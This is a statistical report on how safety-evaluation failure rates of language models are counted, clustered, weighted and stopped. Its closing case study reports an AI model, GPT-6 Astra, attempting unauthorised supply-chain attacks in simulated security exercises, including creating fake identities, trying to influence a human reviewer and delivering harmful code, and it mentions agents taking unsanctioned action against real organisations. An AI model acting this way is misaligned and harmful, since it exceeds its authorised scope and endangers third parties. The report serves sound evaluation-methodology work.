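# Oversampling, retries and deduplication in safety evaluations of language models: effects on statistical power and reported rates

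## How a reported failure rate is made

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model does something that its developer or the public does not want, such as giving instructions for a weapon or leaking private data. Testers write a set of situations, run the model on them, score each result as a failure or not, and report the percentage of failures. Developers publish these percentages in the documents that accompany new models, and government institutes and outside researchers publish their own. The percentage depends on the model and also on which situations the testers chose, how many times they ran each one, and what they counted as one failure.

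An invented example shows how much a reported failure rate depends on the method of counting. A company tests whether its customer-service assistant leaks addresses. Its testers write 20 scenarios, each a single test situation or prompt, and make five runs of each. A run is one complete pass of the model through a scenario, scored once. Every run contains two attempts. A simulated caller asks for another customer's address and, whatever the assistant replies, asks again in different words. The run is a failure if either reply contains the address. One scenario fails in all five runs, another in four, another in two and another in one. The other 16 never fail. In three of the 12 failing runs, both replies leak the address.

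| What the testers count | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with at least one failing run | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Runs | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Scenarios that fail in most of their runs | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Attempts | 15 | 200 | 7.5% |
| Distinct failures, per run | 3 | 100 | 3% |

For the bottom row, an engineer reads the twelve transcripts and finds that two of the four scenarios exposed the same flaw (the assistant believes anyone who claims to be a police officer). That leaves three flaws to repair.

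All five figures are accurate, and they are useful to different people. An operator who wants to know what share of calls will end in a leak needs the 12%, provided that real callers also ask twice. Someone worried about an attacker who will call back four more times needs the 20%. That figure depends heavily on the number of runs. With one run per scenario instead of five, the same assistant would on average show failures in about 12% of scenarios.

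The numerator of a rate is the number of events that count as failures, and the denominator is the number of occasions on which one could have happened. An occasion can be a scenario, a run or an attempt, and the numerator and denominator ought to use the same unit. The 3% does not, because it divides distinct flaws by runs. Another hundred runs might well reveal only the same three flaws, which would halve the "rate". Distinct failures, counted after merging duplicates, are therefore better reported as a list of repairs than as a percentage.

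A rate also needs a population, the set of occasions it describes. The 12% describes twenty scenarios that the testers made up. If they wrote those scenarios because they expected trouble, the prevalence of leaks in real calls (how often a failure occurs in a stated population) could be far lower, and estimating it from the 12% requires weights that correct for the oversampling of difficult cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies the standard statistics of experiments to language-model evaluations, starts with the question of population. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, so the score estimates how the model would do on all of them. This assumption makes an error bar possible. It is easier to accept for school mathematics problems than for prompts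 that a specialist hand-picked to break a model, where the super-population is something like "prompts this specialist might have written".

### Sampling error

Suppose for now that the 100 runs are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, one run's result gives no information about another's. A second batch of 100 would probably give a different count by chance. The standard error measures how much the estimated rate typically varies between batches. For a proportion p from n independent runs it is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 3.2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval, from 5.6% to 18.4%. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

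This formula works badly when the failure rate is near zero, as safety testers hope it will be. If a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. Chandrahas (2026) implements two better, long-established formulas, the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, in *evalci*, a free software library for comparing evaluation results. For 12 failures in 100, the Wilson interval is 7.0% to 19.8%, slightly higher than the simple interval because it allows for the skew in small counts.

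### Rare failures and clean results

If a model fails with probability p in each independent run, it passes all n runs with probability (1−p)^n, so testers see at least one failure with probability 1−(1−p)^n. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, that probability is 63% with 100 runs and 95% with 300. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs, it is less than one in ten with 100 runs, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, the rarer failure would occur about a thousand times daily.

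The same expression can bound the failure rate after a clean result. If testers see no failures in n runs, they can solve (1−p)^n = 0.05 to find the highest rate p at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A report of no failures is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% after 100 runs, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. This bound is one-sided; the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is closer to 3.7/n.

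### Why five runs of one scenario are not five scenarios

Both calculations assumed independent runs, but the runs in the example are not independent. Once the model has failed the police-officer scenario four times, a fifth failure is expected. In the extreme case, 1% of all possible scenarios make the model fail every time and the other 99% never do. A test of 100 different scenarios, run once each, then has a 63% chance of including a bad one, while a test of 20 scenarios, run five times each, has an 18% chance, because the four extra runs only repeat the first result. If the 20 scenarios produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, not the 3% that 100 independent runs would give.

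Real cases fall between this and full independence, and survey statisticians have long described them with the design effect, 1+(m−1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if knowing one result does not help to predict another, and 1 if all runs of a scenario give the same result. The design effect is the factor by which the variance (the square of the standard error) grows compared with independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would have been equally precise.

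An analyst can also calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For each scenario, the analyst adds up the differences between its runs and the overall rate, squares that total, sums the squares over all scenarios, takes the square root and divides by the number of runs. The scenario with five failures contributes (5 × 0.88)², or 19.4, while each clean one contributes (5 × 0.12)², or 0.36. The standard error is 6.2 points, compared with 3.2 from the simple formula. The variance is 3.7 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67, and the 100 runs are worth about 27 independent ones. Wilson's formula with 27 in place of 100 gives a range of roughly 4% to 29%, which is too wide to say much about the model.

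On real data the correction can be just as large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and the clustered one was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation ρ and found it was 0.74 among variants of one school mathematics template and 0.037 among programming tasks from one software repository. So 100 mathematics problems built from ten templates have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and carry about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. Repositories matter less, but 40 tasks from two repositories were still worth only about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

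These are tests of ability, so their values of ρ can't be assumed to hold for jailbreak prompts, but safety evaluations have the same structure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, to test whether a model accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, rather than the 180 prompts, as the independent units because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers. If those answers were as correlated as the ones within Qiu's mathematics templates, the 180 prompts would provide about as much information as 38 independent prompts.

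Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. Qiu repeatedly drew samples from a known pool and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the pool's true score. With 100 problems from ten templates, intervals that ignored the clustering did so 51% of the time, and intervals made by resampling whole templates did so 85% of the time. With programming tasks from two repositories, intervals from the equivalent method contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ beforehand, from a pilot or from other models' results on the same test, and widening the simple interval accordingly.

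Extra runs of a scenario average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in which scenarios the testers picked. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In the address test, most scenarios either always fail or never do, so even unlimited runs of the same twenty would only lower the standard error from 6.2 points to about 6. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 different scenarios would have lowered it to about 3.2.

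### Two models on the same scenarios

Most readers want to know whether one model fails more often than another. A paired comparison tests both models on the same scenarios and takes the difference in each scenario. This cancels much of the chance variation from the choice of scenarios, because a prompt that is unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the other too. If the models are tested on separate scenarios, the uncertainty in both rates adds to the uncertainty in the difference.

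Suppose two models each get one run on the same 200 scenarios. Model A fails in 24 and model B in 14, a gap of five points. Treated as separate samples, the two rates give an interval for the gap of −0.7 to 10.7 points, so the models might be equally safe. Now suppose the records show that both models failed in the same 11 scenarios, A alone failed in 13 and B alone in 3. The 11 shared failures and the scenarios both models passed drop out of the comparison. The remaining 13-to-3 split would be quite surprising if the models were equally prone to fail (an exact test gives a probability of about 2%). The paired interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points.

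Pairing thus usually raises statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. The gain depends on how far the same scenarios are hard for both models. If the two models' scores vary equally, the variance of the difference is proportional to one minus their correlation, so pairing halves it at a correlation of 0.5 and leaves it unchanged at zero. Miller calls this reduction "free", though the paper's worked example gives the reduction at 0.5 as a third because of an arithmetic error. When scenarios also come in groups, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences.

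Pairing requires results for each scenario, which developers often don't publish. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions, but couldn't run a paired test because only totals were public. After a correction for making 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking could have been due to chance. A paired test might have confirmed some of these three.

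Safety comparisons are harder still, because the rates are small. Kaplan asks how to interpret a report that a model's misalignment rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. In a test of ordinary size, with 1,000 independent runs before and 1,000 after, the number of failures would rise from four to nine, which could easily happen by chance. An unpaired test with the conventional 80% power would need about 4,000 runs in each group to detect such a rise, and more if the runs were clustered.

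### Errors that more runs do not remove

Some published confidence intervals are even narrower than the simple formula gives, because they measure only how much the score varies when testers rerun the same scenarios. In the address test, this method would give a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 from the simple formula and 6.2 with clustering. The 1.9-point figure is right for someone who cares only about those twenty scenarios, but published rates are usually used to support broader claims. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds the practice in several well-known benchmarks and in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI warns there that the method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

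Messing is mainly concerned with a different source of error, the scoring. In many evaluations a second language model, the judge, decides whether a reply counts as a failure, and another judge might have decided otherwise. Messing had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and then split the variance of the average score by source. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8%, their disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%, and noise from repeating the same call for less than 0.5%. The judges agreed on most responses, 94% of which were safe, and disagreed on the borderline remainder, which makes up most of the responses counted as failures.

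When Messing added these sources, the usual standard errors turned out to be 53 to 70% too small in the paper's safety and political-ideology applications. A reported margin of error of 3 points should therefore have been about 6 to 10 points. Kaplan cites Messing for a range of 40 to 60%, but the current version of Messing's paper gives 53 to 70%. Neither range should be used as a general correction factor, because the size of the gap depends on the task and the judges.

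How much the choice of judge matters also depends on the claim. Messing's interval allows for variation among new judges, and Messing concedes that it is too wide for someone who wants only the verdict of a fixed panel. In a before-and-after comparison, a judge that is equally strict both times adds the same bias to both rates, so the bias drops out of the difference. Kaplan compares versions of one model in this way, which probably explains much of why Kaplan finds more noise in the model's answers than in the judge and recommends more questions over a better judge. In an absolute rate such as "12% of runs", the bias remains, and more data can make the interval misleading. In Messing's experiment with votes on pairs of chatbot answers, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and a single prompt wording contained the right value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, because they kept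 narrowing around one judge's opinion. On the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the single-judge design. Adding two more wordings and making every call eight times would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the single-judge cost.

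## A worked design: testing one group of scenarios more heavily

Testers who expect most failures to come from a few scenarios often give those scenarios extra runs. A stratum is a group of scenarios that testers define before sampling. Oversampling a stratum means giving it a larger share of the runs than its share of the population the reported rate is meant to describe. An invented test with known failure rates shows how oversampling affects the reported rate and its precision.

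The test has 100 scenarios, all equally important, and a budget of 500 runs. In ten of the scenarios, a user puts the model under pressure, and the model fails in 50% of runs for each one. In each of the other ninety, it fails in 2% of runs. The testers want the average failure rate over all 100 scenarios, which is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%.

Five runs of every scenario would produce about 34 failures, 25 from the pressure group and 9 from the rest. If the testers instead made 250 runs in each group, they could expect 125 failures from the pressure group and 5 from the rest. The pooled rate, all failures divided by all runs, would be 130/500, or 26%. That is nearly four times the rate from five runs per scenario, only because half the runs now come from a tenth of the scenarios.

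To recover the 6.8%, the testers multiply each group's failure rate by the group's share of the target population and add the results. This sum is the weighted rate, which survey statisticians call the stratified estimator. As long as every group gets some runs, the weighted rate equals the true rate on average, however the testers divide the runs. The division changes only how precisely they know each group's rate.

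The weights are an assumption about the population that the runs can't confirm. Treating all scenarios as equally important gives the pressure group a weight of 0.1. If this kind of pressure occurred in only 1% of real conversations, the same 500 runs would give a rate of 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.5%.

### How to divide the runs

The observed rate in a group with true rate p has variance p(1−p)/n after n independent runs. Multiplying that rate by a fixed weight W multiplies its variance by W². The groups' results are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the weighted rate is the sum over groups of W²p(1−p)/n. With 250 runs in each group, the pressure group contributes 0.01 × 0.25/250, or 0.0000100, and the rest contribute 0.81 × 0.0196/250, or 0.0000635. The square root of the total is a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. The ninety scenarios outside the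 pressure group supply 86% of the variance, even though failures there are rare, because together they carry nine times the weight.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best way to divide a fixed number of runs between groups. Each group contributes a term a/n, where a is W²p(1−p), and one more run lowers that term by about a/n². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a run to that group would help, so the best division makes the reduction equal in every group. n should therefore be proportional to the square root of a, which is W√(p(1−p)), the group's weight times the standard deviation of its results. This is Neyman allocation, which *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) credits to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Here the two products are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.9 × 0.14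 = 0.126, so the pressure group should get 28% of the runs. The testers could run each pressure scenario 14 times and each of the others four times, for a total of exactly 500 runs.

| Division of the runs | Pressure group | Other scenarios | Expected pooled rate | Standard error of the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 450 | 6.8% | 0.92 points |
| Neyman | 142 | 358 | 15.6% | 0.79 points |
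| Equal | 250 | 250 | 26.0% | 0.86 points |
| Extreme | 450 | 50 | 45.2% | 1.80 points |

The expected weighted rate is 6.8% in every row. Oversampling can make the estimate modestly more precise: the best division of the 500 runs gives the same precision as about 690 runs divided proportionally. But if the pressure group gets more than about 293 of the 500 runs, the estimate of the overall rate is less precise than it would be without oversampling.

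Neyman's rule also requires the failure rates, which the test is meant to measure. A tester who knows nothing about them has good reason to divide the runs proportionally. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that proportional division gives the tightest error bound among those that hold for any failure rates in the groups. To use Neyman's rule instead, the tester has to estimate each group's variability first. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, uses 5% of each group's questions as a pilot to estimate the variability, then allocates the rest of the budget by Neyman's rule.

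A small pilot can easily miss rare failures. If a group of scenarios fails 2% of the time, 25 runs have a 60% chance of producing no failures. The group's estimated variability is then zero, and the rule, applied literally, gives it no more runs. *TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids this by drawing a plausible value for each group's variability from a probability distribution instead of relying on a single estimate, so a group that has had few runs keeps getting some.

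Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, get their guess from a cheaper model. They have it answer every question ten times, group the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning, and give more of the budget to groups with more disagreement. They also add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that no group's share becomes too small. Because a pass-or-fail result can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, no group can be sampled more than five-thirds as intensively as another. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the method cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with picking questions at random, or the standard error by up to about 15%. This is a useful but modest saving on expert labelling, and it comes from tests of ability in which wrong answers are common.

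### Comparing two models inside the group

The larger gain from oversampling is in what testers learn about the oversampled group itself. Suppose the first model fails 50% of the time in the pressure scenarios, and a second model fails 30% of the time there but matches the first everywhere else. With n independent pressure runs per model, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is SE = √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)/n). Statistical power at the usual 5% level is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.2/SE − 1.96, where 0.2 is the true difference.

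A proportional division gives the pressure group 50 runs per model, and the standard error is 9.6 points. The true difference of 20 points is then 2.09 standard errors, and the power is about 55%. With 250 runs per model, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the power is over 99%.

Oversampling the group would do little to help distinguish the models' overall rates, which are 6.8% for the first and 4.8% for the second. The power to tell them apart rises only from about 35% with the proportional division to 38% with the equal one. The case for oversampling therefore depends mostly on whether anyone will read the group's results separately. Oversampling also leaves fewer runs for the scenarios outside the group. The chance of noticing that a model's failure rate there had doubled from 2% to 4% would drop from roughly 42% with 450 runs per model to 26% with 250.

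### When extra runs repeat the same ten scenarios

The power calculation assumed independent runs, which was reasonable because every pressure scenario failed at the same 50% rate. Real scenarios fail at different rates. If the rates still average 50% but have a standard deviation of about 27 points across scenarios, the correlation ρ between runs of one scenario is 0.3.

With 50 runs, or five per scenario, the design effect is 2.2 and the effective sample size is about 23. With the full 250 runs, or 25 per scenario, the design effect is 8.2 and the effective sample size is about 30. The extra 200 runs add only as much information as seven independent ones, and no number of runs on these ten scenarios could raise the effective sample size above 10/0.3, or about 33. In an unpaired comparison of the two models, with the same correlation in both, the extra runs raise the power from about 29%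 to 37%, whereas independent runs would give 99%.

The same ceiling applies to any repeated measurement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured it for language models that rate each answer ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

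As in the address test, whether this matters depends on what the rate is meant to describe. If it describes how the model behaves under pressure in general, its standard error is about 9 points even with 250 runs. If it describes only these ten scenarios, perhaps because a regulator has required the model to pass exactly these, the standard error falls from 5.9 points with 50 runs to 2.6 with 250. The same question applies to the ten-scenario subset in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra.

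For the general claim, new scenarios again help more than repeats. Fifty pressure scenarios with five runs each also take 250 runs, but give an effective sample size of about 114 and a power of about 88%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives the same advice for tests of AI agents, until the available tasks run out. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends running each coding problem two or three times as a pilot to measure how much the problems differ, then using the remaining runs on new problems. That advice comes from tasks on which models answer fairly consistently, and the paper leaves open whether it holds at settings that make answers more random. In safety work, the obstacle is often writing new scenarios, because a realistic one can take a specialist days to build, while another run of it takes only computing time.

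### Inverse-probability weights

In the worked design, every scenario in a group had the same number of runs. The weighted rate can also be used when a sampler gives each item its own chance of selection, if each result is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. The worked design is a simple case of this weighting. Each pressure run represents 0.1/250 of the target population and each other run represents 0.9/250, nine times as much. The 125 failures under pressure contribute 125 × 0.04, or 5 percentage points, and the 5 other failures contribute 5 × 0.36, or 1.8 points, for a total of 6.8%. One more failure by chance among the other runs would raise the estimate nine times as much as one more among the pressure runs.

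Online platforms do this at scale, because most of what they host is harmless and a plain random sample would contain few violations. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, notes that when samples favour suspicious items, the raw share of bad items can be orders of magnitude above the true share. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a weighted daily measurement that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run for over a year. They estimate the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy, so an image that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw.

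Each day the system gives every piece of content a weight. In the main version, this is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, plus a small constant that keeps the weight above zero. The system samples items with probabilities proportional to their weights, and a language model that can read images labels each sampled item as violating or not, without using the risk score. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled item's views by its probability of selection, then divides the total for violating items by the total for all sampled items.

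When selection depends on views times score, the views cancel in the final calculation and each sampled item is weighted in proportion to one over its score. An item with a score of 0.9 has a relative weight of about 1.1, and one with a score of 0.01 has a weight of 100. So if the safety models miss a harmful image and score it 0.01, it rarely enters the sample, but when it does, it counts about 90 times as much as one they scored 0.9. The weighting keeps the estimate right on average but makes it unstable from day to day. Dobi and colleagues report that a few heavily weighted items can disproportionately affect a day's estimate when violations are very rare.

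Pinterest's dashboards track the problem using an approximate effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 99 items of weight 1 and one item of weight 90, it is about 4. This approximation ignores whether the extra sampling went where the failures are. The equal division in the worked design estimates the overall rate more precisely than the proportional one, even though its effective sample size by this formula is only 305 out of 500.

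In production, the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with labelling the same number of items sampled by views alone. These factors do not measure precision. In the worked design, the equal division multiplied the number of failures by 3.8 but reduced the standard error by only 7%. Dobi and colleagues tested precision more directly in a simulation with 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. The risk scores gave clearly narrower intervals for the same number of labels.

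Dobi and colleagues calculate that the live system, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, has 80% power to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's average level. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels confidential, so outsiders can't convert these figures into percentage points or check them.

Weights correct for selection but not for errors in the labels. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas doubtful labels and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling does, in which case more labels don't help. The standard correction they give subtracts the labeller's false-positive rate from the measured prevalence, then divides the result by the difference between the labeller's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the measured prevalence is 1%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items, the corrected figure is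 0.56%. Pinterest leaves this correction out of its main metric and monitors the two error rates instead. That is reasonable for following a trend while the error rates are stable, but it leaves the absolute level uncertain.

The method also requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. New content without a risk score gets a substitute score, such as the day's median, so that it can still enter the sample. Hand-written attack prompts have no known selection probability, so these weights cannot be used to estimate prevalence from results on them.

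### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

The designs so far fix the number of runs in advance, or at least the rule for dividing them. Evaluators can instead use the results as they come in to decide when to stop. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, argue that fixed-size benchmarks are inefficient because evaluators use them for such different purposes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where it is low.

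*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how optstop works. The tool calculates a credible interval for each scenario and each group of scenarios. This interval is the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and a starting assumption. Optstop stops testing a scenario or group when its interval is narrower than a target, usually 5 percentage points at 97% probability. It also stops when the interval is no longer shrinking, on the grounds that more runs would add little. Scenarios must be run in random order because stopping a group early may leave some of them untested.

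Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. He completed all the planned runs and then checked where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average. For pass-or-fail scoring, which most safety tests use, it would have saved 59% to 84%. Both Pilditch and AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a summary for evaluators, point out that a test with fewer planned runs would save less.

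The tool treats repeated runs of a question as more independent than they may be, which makes intervals narrow too soon. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true rate about 80% of the time. If testing stops once the interval is narrow enough, the result is therefore less reliable than the stated probability suggests.

Adaptive stopping also makes the number of runs depend on the results, which distorts simple averages. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, lets users write their own stopping rules. AISI's *Early Stopping* suggests skipping a question's remaining runs after several consistent results. Suppose testers run each of the 100 scenarios three times, stop if all three results agree, and otherwise continue to ten runs. The pressure scenarios usually give mixed results and get ten runs, while most of the others stop at three.

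| How the testers calculate the rate | Expected result |
|---|---|
| All failures divided by all runs | 12.2% |
| Average of the 100 scenarios' own failure rates | 5.6% |
| Pooled rate within each group, weighted 0.1 and 0.9 | 6.8% |

The first figure, like the 26%, is too high because the pressure scenarios got more than their share of the runs. The second counts every scenario equally but is too low. A scenario that fails 2% of the time usually passes its first three runs, and under the rule testers then stop and record its rate as zero. If any of the first three runs fails, they make seven more, which dilute that failure. The recorded rates for these scenarios therefore average about 0.7% instead of 2%. Pooling within each group avoids the bias here because all the scenarios in a group have the same true rate. Where the rates differ, testers need a statistical model that accounts for the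 number of runs behind each result. Pilditch's tool includes such a model, which estimates the average of the scenarios' underlying rates, so evaluators who use the tool should report that estimate and not a pooled count from the log.

An interval 5 percentage points wide is too wide for rare failures, because it can't distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%. Pilditch's tool includes a safeguard that, by default, requires an interval one-fifth as wide when the estimated rate falls below 1%. In a simulation where the rate in the data was 0.65%, the tool without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the safeguard, whose threshold Pilditch had set at 10%, it stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%. With the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might have been too high to trigger the safeguard.

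Pilditch designed the safeguard for tests of ability, in which a rare success is the important event, so it applies only to rates near zero. If a safety tester scores each safe answer as 1, a model that fails in 1% of runs would have a rate of about 99%, and optstop would stop early without extra caution. Scoring each failure as 1 instead puts the rate near zero, where the safeguard applies. However, the tool's pass-or-fail model doesn't allow any scenario's rate to fall below 0.25%, so it can't estimate a group's failure rate below that either.

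## The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both published results from AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month as its most capable model. The test measured how often the model attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. In such an attack, an intruder plants harmful code in software that the target uses, often by deceiving the people who maintain it. The rate was 12% of runs in OpenAI's figures and 29% in AISI's.

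AISI built the test after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its security exercises took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The new test was entirely simulated.

### How AISI built the test

For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios. Their instructions to it explained which kinds of situation were likely to elicit such attacks. In each scenario, the tested model gets a hacking challenge, with a target to break into and a list of networks it may attack. Earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. Most scenarios open with a summary of many hours of previous work,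 like the ones AI agents write for themselves when a long task no longer fits in their memory. In a typical case, the summary suggests next steps but does not mention a supply-chain attack.

The scenarios are therefore designed to find misbehavior. A rate from them applies to difficult security exercises of the kind AISI's generator produces. It does not estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.

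A second language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, acts as the auditor. It invents the result of every command the tested model gives, using a version of Petri, an open-source tool for such simulations. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each. It also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. Souly and colleagues think these would probably have stopped much of the behaviour, so the rates apply to the model rather than the product customers use.

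Language-model judges graded the runs, using instructions that the researchers had refined and checked against human review. AISI divided the behaviour into five stages. In the first two, the model investigates an outside party and then, on its own machine, develops and tests an attack without affecting anyone else. In the other three, it creates a fake identity, tries to influence a human reviewer and tries to deliver harmful code. AISI's 29% figure includes only runs in which the model tried to deliver the code, whether or not the simulated maintainer blocked it.

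### The published rates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes a summary of AISI's early results. It gives 60 failures in 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 after an edit that more explicitly ruled it out. AISI published its own results on 28 September.

| Published by | Model and scenarios | Failing runs | Rate | 95% interval |
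|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra, original instructions | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5–15.2% |
| OpenAI | Astra, internet use ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.4% |
| AISI | Astra, main result | not given | 29% | about 25–33% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, main result | not given | 6% | about 4–9% |
| AISI | GPT-5.5, fewer scenarios | not given | 0% | unknown |
| AISI | Astra, ten selected scenarios | 26 of 50 | 52% | 39–65% |
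| AISI | Astra, same ten, clarified scope | 4 of 49 | 8% | 3–19% |

These Wilson intervals treat the runs as independent, and those for the 29% and 6% figures assume 500 runs. If repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, as in the worked design, the interval for the 12% figure widens to 8–17% and the interval for the 29% figure widens to 24–35%.

GPT-5.5 has no interval because Souly and colleagues don't give its number of runs. They say only that its results come from "a smaller subset of seeds" (scenarios). Zero failures in 50 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. With 250 runs, the limit would be about 1.2%.

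### Which scenarios are behind the 29%

Souly and colleagues separated out the ten of the 100 scenarios that had most often elicited out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing. They used the other ninety "to measure behaviour across the full distribution of scenarios". This could mean that the 29% covers all 100 scenarios or only the ninety.

Most of the evidence suggests that the main result covers all 100 scenarios. Souly and colleagues call the 29% a share of "all samples", and they label every result from the ten-scenario subset as such, but not the main result. AISI's later report on eight models describes the same evaluation as having 100 scenarios. Leaving out the ten worst scenarios would also be an odd way to represent the full distribution. The appendix to the September report doesn't settle the question, because it prints five starting situations drawn at random from the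 main runs without stating which set each belongs to.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* gives more precise rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate matches 146 failures in 500 runs, and no whole number of failures in 450 runs rounds to it. But 131 failures in 449 runs also rounds to 29.2%, and single runs are missing from two of the other totals. No whole number of failures in either 500 or 450 runs rounds to 6.3%, so a few of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs may be missing too. For example, 31 failures in 495 runs would fit.

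The two readings lead to similar rates. If the 29.2% covers all 100 scenarios, and the 26 failures in the ten-scenario subset are among the 146 failures it counts, the other ninety scenarios failed in 120 of 450 runs, or 27%. If it covers only the ninety, adding the ten would raise the overall rate to about 31%. On either reading, every scenario had five runs, so the pooled rate weights scenarios equally and extra runs of the worst ones did not inflate the 29%.

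### From 12% to 29%

The 17-percentage-point gap between OpenAI's figure and AISI's is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about seven standard errors if the runs were independent, and would still be about three if all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result.

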